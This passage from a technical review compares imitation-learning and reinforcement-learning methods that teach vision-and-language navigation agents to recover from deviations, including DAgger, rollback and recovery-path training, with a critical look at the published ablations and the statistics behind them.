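2. Shift the start sideways, to the left or the right.
3. Turn the agent 45 to 90 degrees from the direction of the route, so that it faces away from the path.
4. Draw a straight line from the new start to the convergence point, with a point about every 5 centimetres, and move each point by random noise with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre.
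5. Join this line to the rest of the standard route, and keep the result only if all of it is walkable and far enough from obstacles.

If the sideways shift is 1 metre, the line back meets the route at about 11 degrees, so the agent must first turn 56 to 101 degrees. Like the point ahead of Pomerleau's van, the convergence point defines a correction that rejoins the route rather than just undoing the shift.

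Guo and colleagues report that adding simulated trajectories to their training data raised success on their own benchmark from 76.7 to 82.2 per cent, a gain of ten of its 180 test cases. They credit the recovery routes in the simulated data, but the 1.7 million trajectories also include ordinary routes through thousands of new scenes, which could explain the gain equally well.

*DA-Nav* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested corrective data more directly. Its agent follows turn-by-turn directions like a phone's and trains in CARLA, a driving simulator. An expert follows the route until the program disturbs its steering. Once the expert is 0.35 metres off its line, it steers back, aiming further ahead when the error is larger so that the return is smooth. Yuan and colleagues discard the frames recorded during the drift because they would teach the agent to swerve. This leaves 158,000 ordinary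 frames and 128,000 recovery frames. The policy also learns to write brief reasoning before it moves, stating whether it has deviated and which way to correct.

| Training on 239 test routes compared | Success, % | Deviations per 100 m | Deviations corrected, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 59.0 | 1.85 | 98.2 |
| Without recovery frames | 29.7 | 1.31 | 15.5 |
| Without written reasoning | 38.9 | 4.30 | 50.1 |

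Without the recovery frames, the success rate halved and the agent rarely returned to its line. Yuan and colleagues take the low number of deviations in this condition as evidence that the agent imitates the expert accurately in ordinary conditions. The counting rule probably explains part of the low number, because a new deviation counts only after the agent has come back within 0.35 metres of the line. An agent that never comes back therefore adds only one deviation, however far it strays. Leaving out the recovery frames also removed 45 per cent of the data, but a smaller dataset alone is unlikely to have cut corrections from 98 to 15 per cent.

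### What invented deviations miss

The deviations in *SocialNav* and *DA-Nav* start beside the correct path and soon rejoin it. But an agent can also end up in a side room, having mistaken a wooden table there for the desk in its instruction. Random disturbances would almost never take the expert into that room, because reaching it requires a right-angled turn and several metres of forward movement in the right order.

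A policy also tends to make the same mistake whenever it sees the same kind of view, so its errors add up where random ones would partly cancel out. *DART* matches the typical size of the policy's errors but not where they occur.

A recovery route in *SocialNav* also lacks images of the agent leaving the original route, because it begins at the displaced position. This gap may matter little for an agent that reads only a few recent images. It matters more for policies that keep images from the whole episode, because *MOON* found that their history impairs recovery after a deviation. Such policies need training examples in which a long history ends off the route.

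### DAgger: letting the policy choose the states

DAgger gets its deviations from the policy. For a navigation agent in a simulator, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's routes, which form the initial dataset.
2. Run the agent through the training episodes. At each step, the expert chooses the action with probability $\beta$, and the policy chooses it otherwise.
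3. At every step, record the instruction, the image and the history, and label them with the action that the expert would take from the agent's current pose, whoever chose the action that the agent carried out.
4. Add these examples to the dataset and keep all the earlier ones.
5. Retrain the policy on the whole dataset, lower $\beta$, and go back to step 2.

With $s_t$ for the agent's true state and $a^*(s_t)$ for the expert's action there, round $n$ changes the dataset $D$ to

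$$D_n = D_{n-1} \cup \{(I, o_t, H_t, a^*(s_t))\}$$

The loss is the same as in teacher forcing, but the image $o_t$ and the history $H_t$ are written without asterisks because they now come from the mixed rollouts. Only the label still comes from the expert. In simulated buildings the expert is the shortest-path planner, often called an oracle because it has access to the full map. It can label every step of every rollout with almost no computation.

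The mixing probability $\beta$ is needed because an early policy performs badly. Without expert actions, the agent may spend most of an episode against a wall, and thousands of labelled images of that wall are little use for training. Expert actions keep it moving towards parts of the route that it would not reach by itself. The policy needs less of this help as it improves, so $\beta$ decreases from round to round.

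Scheduled sampling and student forcing also expose a model to its own output, but they differ from DAgger in the labels they use and the data they keep.

| Method | Who acts in training | Label | Data behind each update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | The expert | The expert's next action on its own route | A fixed set of expert routes |
| Scheduled sampling, for text | The reference text or the model, at random | The next word of the reference text | The current pass only |
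| Student forcing | The policy | The next action on the shortest path from where the agent is | The current rollouts only |
| DAgger | The expert or the policy, at random | The expert's action from where the agent is | All rollouts from all rounds |

In text generation, the label still comes from the reference sentence even when the model's earlier words have made that sentence impossible to continue. A planner avoids this problem because it computes a new label for each position the agent reaches.

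Keeping past data protects the policy against forgetting. Suppose an agent tends to drift left in hallways. Student forcing trains it on many corrections to the right, and the drift stops. Its rollouts then no longer contain hallways seen from too far left, so later updates can erase the correction and the drift can return. Krantz and colleagues point out that after each round, DAgger optimises the policy over all past experience. DAgger's guarantee of linear error growth also relies on this accumulation. The drawback is that the dataset accumulates mistakes the current policy no longer makes.

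### The first test in continuous buildings

Krantz and colleagues tried DAgger on the continuous task in 2020. In round $n$, the expert acted with probability $0.75^n$. In each round, they collected 5,000 routes and then made four training passes over everything collected so far. Training took 6 to 10 rounds, depending on the model. *SASRA* (Irshad, Mithun and colleagues, 2021) describes the same type of schedule for its agent on this benchmark.

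If the rounds are numbered from zero, the expert chooses every action in the first round, 75 per cent in the second, 24 per cent in the sixth and 8 per cent in the tenth. If all rollouts are equally long, the policy chooses about 45 per cent of the actions in the dataset over six rounds and about 62 per cent over ten. Much of the data is therefore still collected while the expert is in control or just after it has corrected the agent.

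Krantz and colleagues tested two recurrent agents. The simpler one compresses the instruction into a single vector, and the other uses attention to pick out the relevant words and parts of the image.

| Success, % | Training buildings, teacher forcing | Training buildings, DAgger | Val-unseen, teacher forcing | Val-unseen, DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent | 25 | 34 | 20 | 26 |
| Attention agent | 27 | 33 | 23 | 27 |

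On new routes in the training buildings, both teacher-forced agents failed about three times in four. Their success rates were only 4 or 5 points lower in unfamiliar buildings, so unfamiliar surroundings cannot have been the main cause of failure. DAgger raised success rates in the training buildings by 6 to 9 points, which is evidence that exposure bias was one cause. But both agents still failed on about two-thirds of the routes there, and many of those failures probably occurred because these small networks extracted too little information from the instructions and images.

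DAgger raised the success rate more when the agent started from a better policy. Krantz and colleagues first trained the attention agent on extra routes with machine-written instructions, and also trained it to estimate how much of the route it had completed. This agent succeeded in 24 per cent of val-unseen episodes before DAgger and 32 per cent after.

DAgger also involved more training, with about 1.1 million passes over individual routes across ten rounds, compared with at most 325,000 for teacher forcing. Krantz and colleagues trained both versions until val-unseen performance stopped improving, so the extra passes are unlikely to explain the whole gain.

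### Later ablations

*Weakly-Supervised Multi-Granularity Map Learning for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2022) studies an agent that builds a map as it moves, and includes an ablation comparing DAgger with training only on expert routes. *MemVLN* (2026) adds DAgger data to the training of a policy built on a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model. In *DAgger Diffusion Navigation* (2025), Shi, Deng and colleagues test DAgger on a diffusion policy that outputs its next position directly instead of choosing from a fixed list of actions.

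| Agent | Tested on | Gain in success, points | Gain in oracle success, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krantz and colleagues, simple | R2R-CE | 6 | 10 |
| Krantz and colleagues, attention | R2R-CE | 4 | 2 |
| Multi-granularity map | R2R-CE | 14.3 | 17.6 |
| *MemVLN* | R2R-CE | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| *MemVLN* | RxR-CE | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Shi and colleagues | Three single buildings | 62.3 | 28.3 |

DAgger raised the map-building agent's success rate from 24.6 to 38.9 per cent and its average path length from 7.9 to 10 metres. Reference routes average about 10 metres, so the version without DAgger often stopped too soon or got stuck. In four of the six rows, oracle success rose more than success did, so in those cases DAgger mostly helped agents reach the goal area and did less to make them stop there.

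*MemVLN* describes its gains as significant, but its gain on R2R-CE is 0.6 points, or 11 episodes out of 1,839, which could easily be chance. In *NaVid* (2024), DAgger samples improved the policy, but the improvements became minimal as the training set grew from 330,000 to 510,000 samples in the DAgger phase. Large pre-trained models may generalise better to views near the route and so have less to gain from corrections. One batch of corrections, gathered from an early version of the policy, may also no longer match the mistakes that the final version makes. Neither ablation separates these explanations.

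The very large effects in *DAgger Diffusion Navigation* show how a policy copes with drift in a building it knows, so they are not comparable with val-unseen scores. Shi and colleagues chose one building for each of three types of surroundings (open areas, narrow spaces and stairs) and trained a separate model on each. Most of their scores are multiples of 1/15 or 1/21, which suggests about 20 test episodes per building.

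The agent trained without DAgger showed severe exposure bias. It succeeded in 21.0 per cent of episodes and collided 238 times per episode on average, and Shi and colleagues show it failing even on a route from its training set. It came within range of the goal in 59.3 per cent of episodes but failed to stop there in most of them. The agent stops when a small network estimates that the remaining distance is short enough. Before DAgger, that network had never made an estimate from a position off the expert's path, which may be why the agent so often failed to stop at the goal. With DAgger, success rose to 83.3 per cent and collisions fell to 14 per episode.

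### How long the policy should keep control

When a random draw at each step decides whether the expert or the policy acts, the policy rarely keeps control for long unless it acts on most steps. If it controls half of the steps, the chance that it controls ten in a row from a given step is 0.1 per cent, compared with 35 per cent if it controls 90 per cent of them. A high $\beta$ therefore produces many small deviations that the expert corrects almost at once, and hardly any of the long departures that end in the wrong room.

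Shi and colleagues varied the share of steps on which the expert took over during training. The success rate was 63.8 per cent with a 75 per cent share, about 77 per cent with shares of 50 and 25 per cent, and 83.3 per cent with a 10 per cent share. But SPL was highest, at 75.4, with a 25 per cent share, and fell to 71.0 at 10 per cent. They suggest that a policy trained with little guidance learns to take a poor action first and correct it afterwards.

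*Efficient-VLN* changes the balance within each rollout instead of between rounds. The probability that the policy chooses the action at step $t$ is

$$P_{\text{policy}}(t) = a^{\,t/T}$$

where $T$ is the length of the reference path and $a$ is a number between 0 and 1. The policy starts with full control and gradually gives it up. For $a = 0.5$ and a 56-step path:

| Step | $t/T$ | Policy's share of control, % |
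|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 28 | 0.5 | 71 |
| 56 | 1 | 50 |
| 112 | 2 | 25 |
| 168 | 3 | 12.5 |

Under the decaying schedule, the policy makes about 72 per cent of the decisions over the first 56 steps and controls all of the first ten steps in 57 per cent of rollouts. With a constant share of 72 per cent, it would control all ten in only 4 per cent of rollouts. The decaying schedule therefore puts many more sustained departures in the dataset. As a rollout continues, the expert takes over more of the steps and brings the agent to the goal, which limits how long it wanders.

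The paper's stated reason is that early errors affect everything after them, while errors near the end have little influence. The claim about late errors is doubtful, because one wrong decision near the goal can make the agent stop in the wrong place. The schedule does not neglect the end of the route, however, since with $a = 0.5$ the policy still makes half of the decisions when $t = T$.

*Efficient-VLN* compared three constant schedules with three decaying ones, matched so that the expert chose about 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the actions. At 70 per cent, the two types performed similarly. At 30 per cent, the decaying schedule ($a = 0.6$) did much better:

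| Expert chooses about 30% of actions | R2R-CE success, % | R2R-CE steps per episode | RxR-CE success, % | RxR-CE steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant share | 60.3 | 167 | 63.8 | 218 |
| Decaying share | 67.8 | 150 | 75.6 | 142 |

Both rows use DAgger, so the differences of 7.5 and 11.8 points come only from the schedule. They are still larger than what *MemVLN* gained from adding DAgger. Which states the rollouts visit may therefore matter more than whether the training data include rollouts.

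### What the corrections cost

Yuan and colleagues object that DAgger needs a simulator running during training, which they consider too computationally demanding for large vision-language models. Recent work has reduced the computation by running a single round, as Wei and colleagues did for StreamVLN. *Efficient-VLN* used an initial policy to collect 30,000 rollouts, the same as its number of expert routes, before the final training.

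A rough estimate suggests that, with one round of DAgger, collecting the data takes less processor time than training. The *Efficient-VLN* policy takes 159 milliseconds on one H200 graphics processor to choose four actions. At 150 actions per rollout, 30,000 rollouts would take about 50 hours of processor time, or about 280 hours without the caching that makes this policy fast, plus the simulator's own work. Training took 544 hours. Running DAgger for ten rounds, as Krantz and colleagues did, would multiply both collection and training. But with a single round, the corrections fit the first policy's mistakes, and the data don't show where the retrained policy goes wrong.

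The need for an expert that knows the map is harder to avoid. A planner can label any position in a scanned building, but it cannot do this for a video of a house tour, which shows only the views along the camera's path. On a physical robot, a person would have to supply the labels while an unreliable policy drives. Laskey and colleagues designed *DART* partly to avoid this. On a simulated humanoid, their noisy demonstrations earned about 5 per cent less reward than clean ones, while the policies DAgger ran to collect data earned 80 per cent less than the expert. On a real robot, this gap could mean many more falls.

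Some labels also depend on facts that the agent cannot observe. Suppose that the agent has wandered into a side corridor and faces a blank wall. The planner has access to the kitchen's location and turns toward it. If half of the similar training examples are labeled "left" and half "right", the policy can do no better than give each turn a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 per step, however many more examples it receives. It may then turn left, see almost the same wall, and turn back to the right.

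The visual history can resolve some of these cases. If the last images show the agent turning right into the corridor, a policy that takes them as input can infer the way back. In other cases, neither the images nor the instruction indicates the way back, and sometimes the planner's correction contradicts the instruction.

### Do agents trained on their own runs go round in circles?

An objection from 2019, when most agents still moved between fixed viewpoints, is that student-forced agents fall into loops. This might happen because an agent that controls every step from the start spends much of training lost, and its histories fill up with returns to the same places. The loss also scores each step separately. It penalizes going back and forth between two spots no more than the same number of unrelated mistakes, so nothing in training specifically discourages repetition.

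One reply is that an agent that always followed the labels could not loop, because each move along the planner's path shortens the distance to the goal. Loops must therefore come from labels that the policy has failed to learn, or could not learn from what it observed. Another reply is that DAgger, unlike pure student forcing, keeps the expert's complete routes in the dataset and lets the expert interrupt long stretches of wandering.

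The step counts from *Efficient-VLN* partly support both sides. With a constant schedule that let the policy control 70 per cent of steps, the trained agent took 218 steps per episode on RxR-CE. With the decaying schedule, which gave the policy about the same overall share, it took 142. The amount of control given to the policy during training therefore does not by itself explain the longer episodes, but giving it control late in a rollout may. Longer episodes are only indirect evidence of loops, since an agent that explores a wrong room and comes back also takes more steps.

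Shi and colleagues found that their agent succeeded in 91.4 per cent of episodes when it was given its three latest observations, but in 74.3 per cent when it was given five. They suggest that longer histories can mislead the agent by including stretches in which it was stuck or kept turning on the spot. Length alone does not explain the difference, because the agent succeeded in 89.2 per cent of episodes when its history contained every fourth waypoint from the whole route.

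DAgger has not eliminated the behaviour either. NaVid, the policy that Wang, Xia and colleagues saw rotating near the goal, was trained on DAgger samples. Anyone training such an agent can measure the problem by counting how often the agent returns to within one forward step and one turn of an earlier pose, before and after adding its own rollouts to the training data.

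## Deciding what to teach after a deviation

Suppose an agent is following the instruction "walk straight" down a hallway and wanders through an open door into a side room. DAgger labels the agent's position with the planner's next action. The shortest path leads back through the door, so the agent has to turn around. In R2R-CE a half turn takes twelve actions, so the dataset gains twelve examples that pair "walk straight" with "turn left".

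He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nipping the Drift in the Bud*, call this conflict instruction-state misalignment. They argue that such labels confuse the policy about what the words mean. Ke and colleagues had noted in 2019 that an instruction stops applying once the agent has left the path, but He, Liu and colleagues also claim that training on the corrections can do damage.

The label is still the right action. A person who took the wrong door would also turn round, because the instruction describes the route and not every movement along it. A policy that can detect when it has left the route can learn both to go forward in the hallway and to turn round in the side room. The conflict does harm only if the policy can't detect this, because similar inputs then have opposite labels and training produces a compromise between them. The behavioural inertia that *MOON* measured suggests that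 policies often fail to detect that they have left the route.

How much a correction contradicts the instruction also depends on its size. An agent that is 1 metre to the side of a straight route can aim for a point 2 metres further along it by heading about 27 degrees towards the route, which hardly contradicts "walk straight". The contradiction is serious when the agent has to retrace its steps. He and colleagues give an example of this problem but don't count how often it occurs. One could estimate its frequency by measuring what share of the off-route labels in a DAgger dataset begin a turn of more than, say, 120 degrees.

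There are several ways to respond:

- label the off-route state with the way back, as DAgger does;
- return the agent to the last good state and teach the way forward from there;
- teach the way back, but add words that match it;
- pair the action that the policy chose with a better one and train the policy to prefer the better one, as *AVERT-VLN* does with corrections collected while the agent runs.

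Preference pairs change the form of the training signal but don't determine which state to train on. If the pair comes from the side room, the preferred action for the instruction "walk straight" is still "turn left".

### Returning to the last good state

BudVLN, the method that He and colleagues propose, starts from a trained policy and runs it once on each training instruction, always taking the most probable action. After a successful run, it refines the policy with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. A run counts as a failure if any of four things happens:

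- the agent is more than 3 metres from the reference path, or its heading is wrong by more than 120 degrees;
- it reaches no new waypoint on the reference route for 60 steps;
- it stops more than 3 metres from the goal;
- it enters the goal zone but doesn't stop within a grace period.

After a failure, BudVLN builds a new training example in four steps:

1. Find the anchor, which is the furthest waypoint along the reference route that the agent reached before it failed.
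2. Keep the agent's own images and actions up to the anchor, and delete everything after it.
3. Reset the simulator to the anchor and let the planner compute the actions from there to the goal.
4. Train the policy on the planner's actions.

In the hallway, the anchor might be a waypoint just before the open door. The label there is "move forward", which agrees with the instruction.

Write $H_a$ for the history up to the anchor and $a^*_0, a^*_1, \dots$ for the planner's actions after it. The loss is

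$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} w_t \log \pi_\theta(a^*_t \mid H_a, a^*_0, \dots, a^*_{t-1})$$

The weight $w_t$ is 1 at the anchor and decays exponentially. If it fell by 10 per cent per step, the first seven actions of a 40-action completion would carry just over half of the total weight. The decisions right after the anchor therefore count most, and these are usually the ones the agent got wrong.

This timing is an advantage because the anchor usually comes before the original mistake, while a label at the point where the agent crosses a distance threshold can come too late to correct it. The anchor may still come after the mistake if the agent is already facing the wrong way when it passes close to a waypoint. The planner's first action is then a small turn back towards the route.

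Rollback removes only part of the mismatch between training and use. The history before the anchor comes from the policy, as it will at run time, but everything after it comes from the planner, as in teacher forcing, and no example starts in the side room.

### Teaching the way back in repeated rounds

Yu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *CorrectNav*, take the opposite approach. They first train a 7-billion-parameter policy on 2.1 million expert steps from R2R-CE and RxR-CE, with random changes to the camera's height, field of view and resolution and to the lighting. The trained policy still makes mistakes on the routes it learned from, and these mistakes supply the corrections. One round has five steps:

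1. Run the policy on the training routes.
2. In each run that goes wrong, find the first position $M_t$ that is further than a threshold $S$ from the reference route.
3. Find the point on the route nearest to $M_t$ and the next reference point after it, $G_{k+1}$. Let a planner compute a path from $M_t$ through $G_{k+1}$ and the remaining reference points to the goal.
4. Take the image at $M_t$ and the ones around it. Have a general vision-language model describe the landmarks in them and write questions and answers about colours, relative positions and the robot's orientation.
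5. Continue training on a random half of the recovery paths and their image data, together with half as many ordinary expert routes.

The loss covers only the planner's path. The drift before $M_t$ stays in the policy's input as history, but the policy doesn't learn to imitate it. The data therefore include long histories that end off the route. The invented recovery routes of *SocialNav* lack such histories.

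The labels contradict the instruction less than the side-room example suggests, because the path leads to the next reference point instead of retracing the agent's steps. The labels also begin at the first step beyond the threshold, so if the agent went on to cross a whole room in the wrong direction, that part of the run supplies none. *CorrectNav* therefore mainly tests early recovery, where misalignment should be mildest.

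The search for deviations uses straight-line distance, so it can count an agent on the wrong side of a wall as being on the route. Also, where a route doubles back, the nearest point may belong to a later stretch, and the recovery path then skips part of the instruction. This error is more likely on the indirect routes of RxR-CE.

To find out which parts of the method help, Yu and colleagues removed one at a time from the first round:

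| First round of training | R2R-CE success, % | R2R-CE SPL | RxR-CE success, % | RxR-CE SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 63.0 | 59.0 | 63.1 | 57.0 |
| Without recovery paths | 59.2 | 57.2 | 60.7 | 55.1 |
| Without descriptions and questions | 60.1 | 56.5 | 61.0 | 56.3 |
| Without the sampling rule | 60.0 | 57.5 | 62.2 | 56.2 |

Recovery paths made the largest difference to success on both benchmarks. The 3.8-point difference on R2R-CE is about 70 episodes, or 2.4 standard errors treating the two scores as independent. The 2.4-point difference on RxR-CE is about 88 episodes, or 2.1 standard errors. Chance is an unlikely explanation for both, although each condition was trained only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. The descriptions and questions contributed nearly as much as the recovery paths, so part of the benefit comes from recognising what is in view at the moment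 of the mistake.

Success rose over three rounds, to 65.1 per cent on R2R-CE and 69.3 per cent on RxR-CE, and Yu and colleagues stopped when it fell in the fourth. Each round collects errors from the latest policy, so the corrections match its current mistakes. The later rounds added 6.2 points on RxR-CE but only 2.1 on R2R-CE, perhaps because RxR-CE's longer routes leave more time to recover. The researchers chose the stopping point on val-unseen, so the final figures are probably a little too high. Initial training took 80 hours on eight A100 graphics processors, and each round took 20 hours, or about 160 processor hours.

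Yu and colleagues also show two episodes in which the policy failed before these rounds but recovered after them. In one, the agent went through the wrong door, saw no steps like those in the instruction, came out and took the correct side door. Misaligned labels should make this kind of behaviour hard to learn, though two selected episodes are weak evidence.

Yu and colleagues also tested their policy on a four-legged robot in an office, a home and a campus. The robot completed 46 of 60 complex instructions with their policy, compared with 14 with NaVid and 10 with NaVILA. They credit mainly the correction training, but the three policies differ in many other ways, and the test didn't include their own policy without that training.

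### Changing the words instead of the label

*DecoVLN* (Xin, Li and colleagues, 2026) also teaches the policy to return to the expert's route. The policy first trains on expert routes with small random offsets in each movement, which imitate wheel slip. It then runs on its own, and when it leaves the expert's route, a shortest-path planner supplies actions that lead it back. Xin and colleagues switch off the offsets at this stage to keep the corrections accurate.

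They acknowledge that the agent can still lose track of where it is when landmarks disappear, and that the system can't yet handle what they call "total deviation". They plan to add a reasoning module that searches the history for a reliable waypoint, backtracks to it and replans. This would be a form of rollback at run time. A simulator can reset an agent to an earlier position, but a robot has to turn round and walk there, and BudVLN's rollback examples don't include the walk back.

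*ReflectVLN* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the recovery actions and adds language that fits them. One 3-billion-parameter model writes a short sub-goal, and a second model of the same size turns the sub-goal, the instruction and the recent images into movement. The policy runs once on its training routes. Where it fails or strays badly, a planner with access to the map computes the way back. A larger vision-language model then describes the correction and its visual cues. A checker compares each description with the planner's steps and the recorded images, and repairs or discards those that don't match. This adds about 100,000 examples to the 1.5 million from expert routes.

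In the side room, the movement model might receive "turn round and leave the room" as well as "walk straight". The label "turn left" then agrees with the more specific instruction. This resolves the contradiction without discarding the off-route state, but at run time the agent must detect its error and request a new sub-goal.

*ReflectVLN* reports success rates of 62.8 per cent on R2R-CE and 66.0 per cent on RxR-CE, but no ablation isolates the effect of the recovery data. In a test of the pre-training stage, one version scored 60.0 per cent on R2R-CE. If that version had not yet received the recovery data, as seems likely, the second stage, which also included the sub-goals and a further epoch of training, added 2.8 points in total. Wang, Yang and colleagues also say their system outperforms the first round of *CorrectNav*, for which they list 61.4 per cent on R2R-CE. Yu and colleagues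 give 63.0 per cent, which would put *CorrectNav* slightly ahead.

*Joint On-and-Off Policy Learning for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) assumes that corrections are the most useful part of the data. It ranks DAgger runs by the share of actions in which the planner corrected a mistake, and trains on those with the most corrections first. This order would be risky if contradictory labels did serious harm, because the runs with the most corrections probably also contain the most contradictory labels.

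### How strong the evidence for rollback is

He and colleagues tested BudVLN on a base policy that follows StreamVLN. These are their results on R2R-CE:

| Training | Success, % | SPL | Oracle success, % | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 57.0 | 50.5 | 64.3 | – |
| Base, then DAgger | 57.1 | 50.7 | 64.3 | 114 |
| Base, then rollback | 57.2 | 50.1 | 64.0 | – |
| Base, then rollback and GRPO | 57.6 | 51.1 | 65.6 | 27 |

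They compare DAgger with the full method and attribute DAgger's lower score to labels that conflict with the agent's history. But the full method also includes reinforcement learning (GRPO), which is unrelated to the choice of label. A more direct comparison is DAgger against rollback alone, which differ by 0.1 points, or about 2 of the 1,839 episodes. Rollback alone also has slightly lower SPL and oracle success than DAgger. Since the table has no row for GRPO without rollback, the remaining gain could come entirely from GRPO.

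Even the full method's gain over the base is too small to establish an effect. The gain is 0.6 points, or about 11 episodes, and a success rate near 57 per cent has a standard error of about 1.2 points on this many episodes. Both policies ran the same episodes, so the comparison is more precise than one between independent samples. But a net gain of 11 would be significant at the usual 95 per cent level only if no more than about 30 episodes changed outcome in either direction. Two versions of a policy with different training probably disagree on more than that. If they disagreed on a tenth of the episodes, the standard error of the difference would be 0.7 points, which is larger than the gain.

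The base policy had almost certainly received DAgger training already. He and colleagues state that they strictly follow StreamVLN's pre-training setup, which includes 240,000 DAgger samples, and their base policy scores close to the published StreamVLN. The DAgger row therefore measures the effect of additional DAgger training. The 0.1-point gain could mean that the labels conflict with the instruction, as He and colleagues believe, or just that the policy had little left to learn from the labels.

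Wei and colleagues measured the effect of StreamVLN's original DAgger data while keeping the rest of the data unchanged. Adding it raised success on R2R-CE from 50.2 to 56.4 per cent of episodes, according to their table (their text gives the gain as 5.5 points). Oracle success rose from 56.4 to 63.6 per cent. Some of this could come from having more navigation data of any kind. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that recovery labels mostly confuse a policy, since StreamVLN succeeded in about 114 more episodes when labels of this kind were first added.

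BudVLN's results on RxR-CE look better. It succeeded in 56.1 per cent of episodes, 3.2 points more than the 52.9 per cent that He and colleagues list for StreamVLN. That gain is nearly three standard errors. But Wei and colleagues also report 54.4 per cent for a version of StreamVLN trained on additional data, which reduces the gain to 1.7 points, or about one and a half standard errors. Both comparisons test the full method, so they don't isolate the effect of rollback.

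The saving in computation is clearer. The full BudVLN method took 27 GPU hours, about a quarter of DAgger's 114, so it takes relatively little compute to try on a policy already trained with DAgger. The saving is not evidence about which labels are better, though, because the 114 hours of further DAgger barely improved this base policy, and a shorter run might have done as well.

### Avoiding mistakes or recovering from them

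BudVLN, by He and colleagues, is meant to teach the agent to avoid a wrong turn, while CorrectNav, by Yu and colleagues, is meant to teach it what to do after one. They reach 57.6 and 65.1 per cent on R2R-CE, but most of that gap has other causes. Even without recovery paths, CorrectNav reached 59.2 per cent in its first round, which is higher than the full BudVLN. The two policies had different initial training, with different data and camera randomisation.

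Comparisons within each study are more informative:

| Study | Where the labels start | Comparison | Gain in R2R-CE success, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | States on the policy's own runs | With and without DAgger data | 6.2 |
| He and colleagues | States on the policy's own runs | Further DAgger on a StreamVLN base | 0.1 |
| He and colleagues | Last good waypoint | Rollback on the same base | 0.2 |
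| Yu and colleagues | First step beyond the threshold | With and without recovery paths, first round | 3.8 |

Recovery labels have the better record so far. They produced clear gains in two studies where the policy had no such labels before, while rollback has been tested only on a policy that already had them. The table therefore doesn't show how well rollback would have worked on a policy without recovery labels.

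In the two-state model of leaving and rejoining the route, rollback is meant to lower $e$, the chance of leaving the route at each step, and recovery training is meant to raise $r$, the chance of returning. In the earlier illustrative example, halving $e$ left 76 per cent of runs on the route at step 56, and setting $r$ to 5 per cent left 84 per cent. Doing both would leave 91 per cent, so there is no need to choose only one. The same failed run supplies both the anchor and the off-route state, and a planner can label both.

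Teaching recovery matters more for a physical robot, because wheel slip or a knock can push it off its route however well it has been trained to avoid errors. In a simulator without such disturbances, a policy that rarely errs has less need to recover.

A mixed rule would follow from the misalignment argument. If the agent needs only a modest turn to get back, the recovery label fits the instruction well enough to use. If the agent must start with a half turn, one could train on the anchor instead, or keep the recovery label and add a matching sub-goal, as in *ReflectVLN*. Experiments would have to determine the threshold between these cases.

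### A comparison that would decide it

The experiment should start from a policy without any corrective training. StreamVLN after its first epoch, when it succeeded in 45.6 per cent of R2R-CE episodes, is a suitable base. One would run it once on the training routes, collect its failures, and make four datasets:

- further expert routes, as a control;
- the way forward from the anchor of each failed run;
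- the way back from the first step beyond the threshold in the same runs;
- an equal mixture of the way forward and the way back.

Every version should use the same number of labelled actions, the same general image and video data, and the same learning rate, and none should use reinforcement learning. Several training runs per dataset would show how much the results vary by chance.

Overall success alone wouldn't explain a difference between the versions. Three further measurements would:

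| Measurement | If misalignment is the main problem | If missing recovery labels are the main problem |
|---|---|---|
| How often the agent leaves the route | Way-back training does worse than way-forward training | Little difference |
| Success from the expert's position and history | Way-back training does worse, mostly on plain instructions such as "walk straight" | Little difference |
| Success after a forced wrong turn in randomly chosen episodes | Way-back training helps little | Way-back training does clearly better |

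Splitting the way-back dataset by the size of the first turn would also help. If misalignment with the instruction is the problem, examples that start with a half turn should harm performance, while those that start with a small correction should not. If both kinds of example are equally useful, the contradiction with the instruction matters little in practice.

The benchmarks can settle this only if the effect is reasonably large. If one version succeeds where the other fails on a tenth of the episodes, a difference of about 1.5 points would be distinguishable from chance on the 1,839 episodes of R2R-CE, before allowing for variation between training runs. Detecting a difference of half a point, about the size of the gap between BudVLN and DAgger, would require about 16,000 episodes, nearly three times as many as R2R-CE and RxR-CE have together in val-unseen.

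## Training by trial and error on the agent's own routes

DAgger, rollback and recovery paths all need a planner to supply the right action for each state. With reinforcement learning, the agent can do without these labels. It runs its own routes, receives a score for each and learns to repeat the actions from the better ones. Write $\tau$ for a complete rollout and $R(\tau)$ for its reward. Training then looks for

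$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\,[R(\tau)]$$

This average is over the policy's own rollouts, so the images and histories come from $d_{\pi_\theta}$, the distribution the agent will act on, and they change as the policy changes. If the policy tends to miss the wooden desk, the training data include what happens afterwards, such as the wrong rooms and the long histories that end there. Some mismatch remains, because agents sample their actions during training but usually take the most probable one at test time, and the test buildings are new.

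Scoring the result of a route also avoids relying on planner labels, which can depend on facts the agent cannot observe and can contradict the instruction. But it gives the agent much less information. A planner can label all 56 actions of an average R2R-CE route, while a reward at the end is a single number for the whole route.

### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Most recent navigation work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers first developed for training language models in mathematical reasoning. One update has five steps:

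1. Run the policy $G$ times on the same instruction from the same start, sampling each action from the policy's probabilities.
2. Give each route $i$ a reward $R_i$.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each $R_i$.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the route's advantage, $A_i$.
5. Make the actions on routes with a positive advantage more probable and those on routes with a negative advantage less probable, with a limit on the change.

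With $\bar{R}$ for the group's mean reward and $\sigma_R$ for the standard deviation of its rewards,

$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\bar{R}}{\sigma_R}, \qquad \rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid I,o_{i,t},H_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_{i,t}\mid I,o_{i,t},H_{i,t})}$$

and the update increases the average, over all actions in the group, of

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

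The ratio $\rho$ is an action's new probability divided by its probability when the agent ran the route. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, an action that had a probability of 0.30 contributes no further gradient once its probability rises above 0.36 if its advantage is positive, or falls below 0.24 if its advantage is negative. Many versions also add a penalty for moving far from the initial policy.

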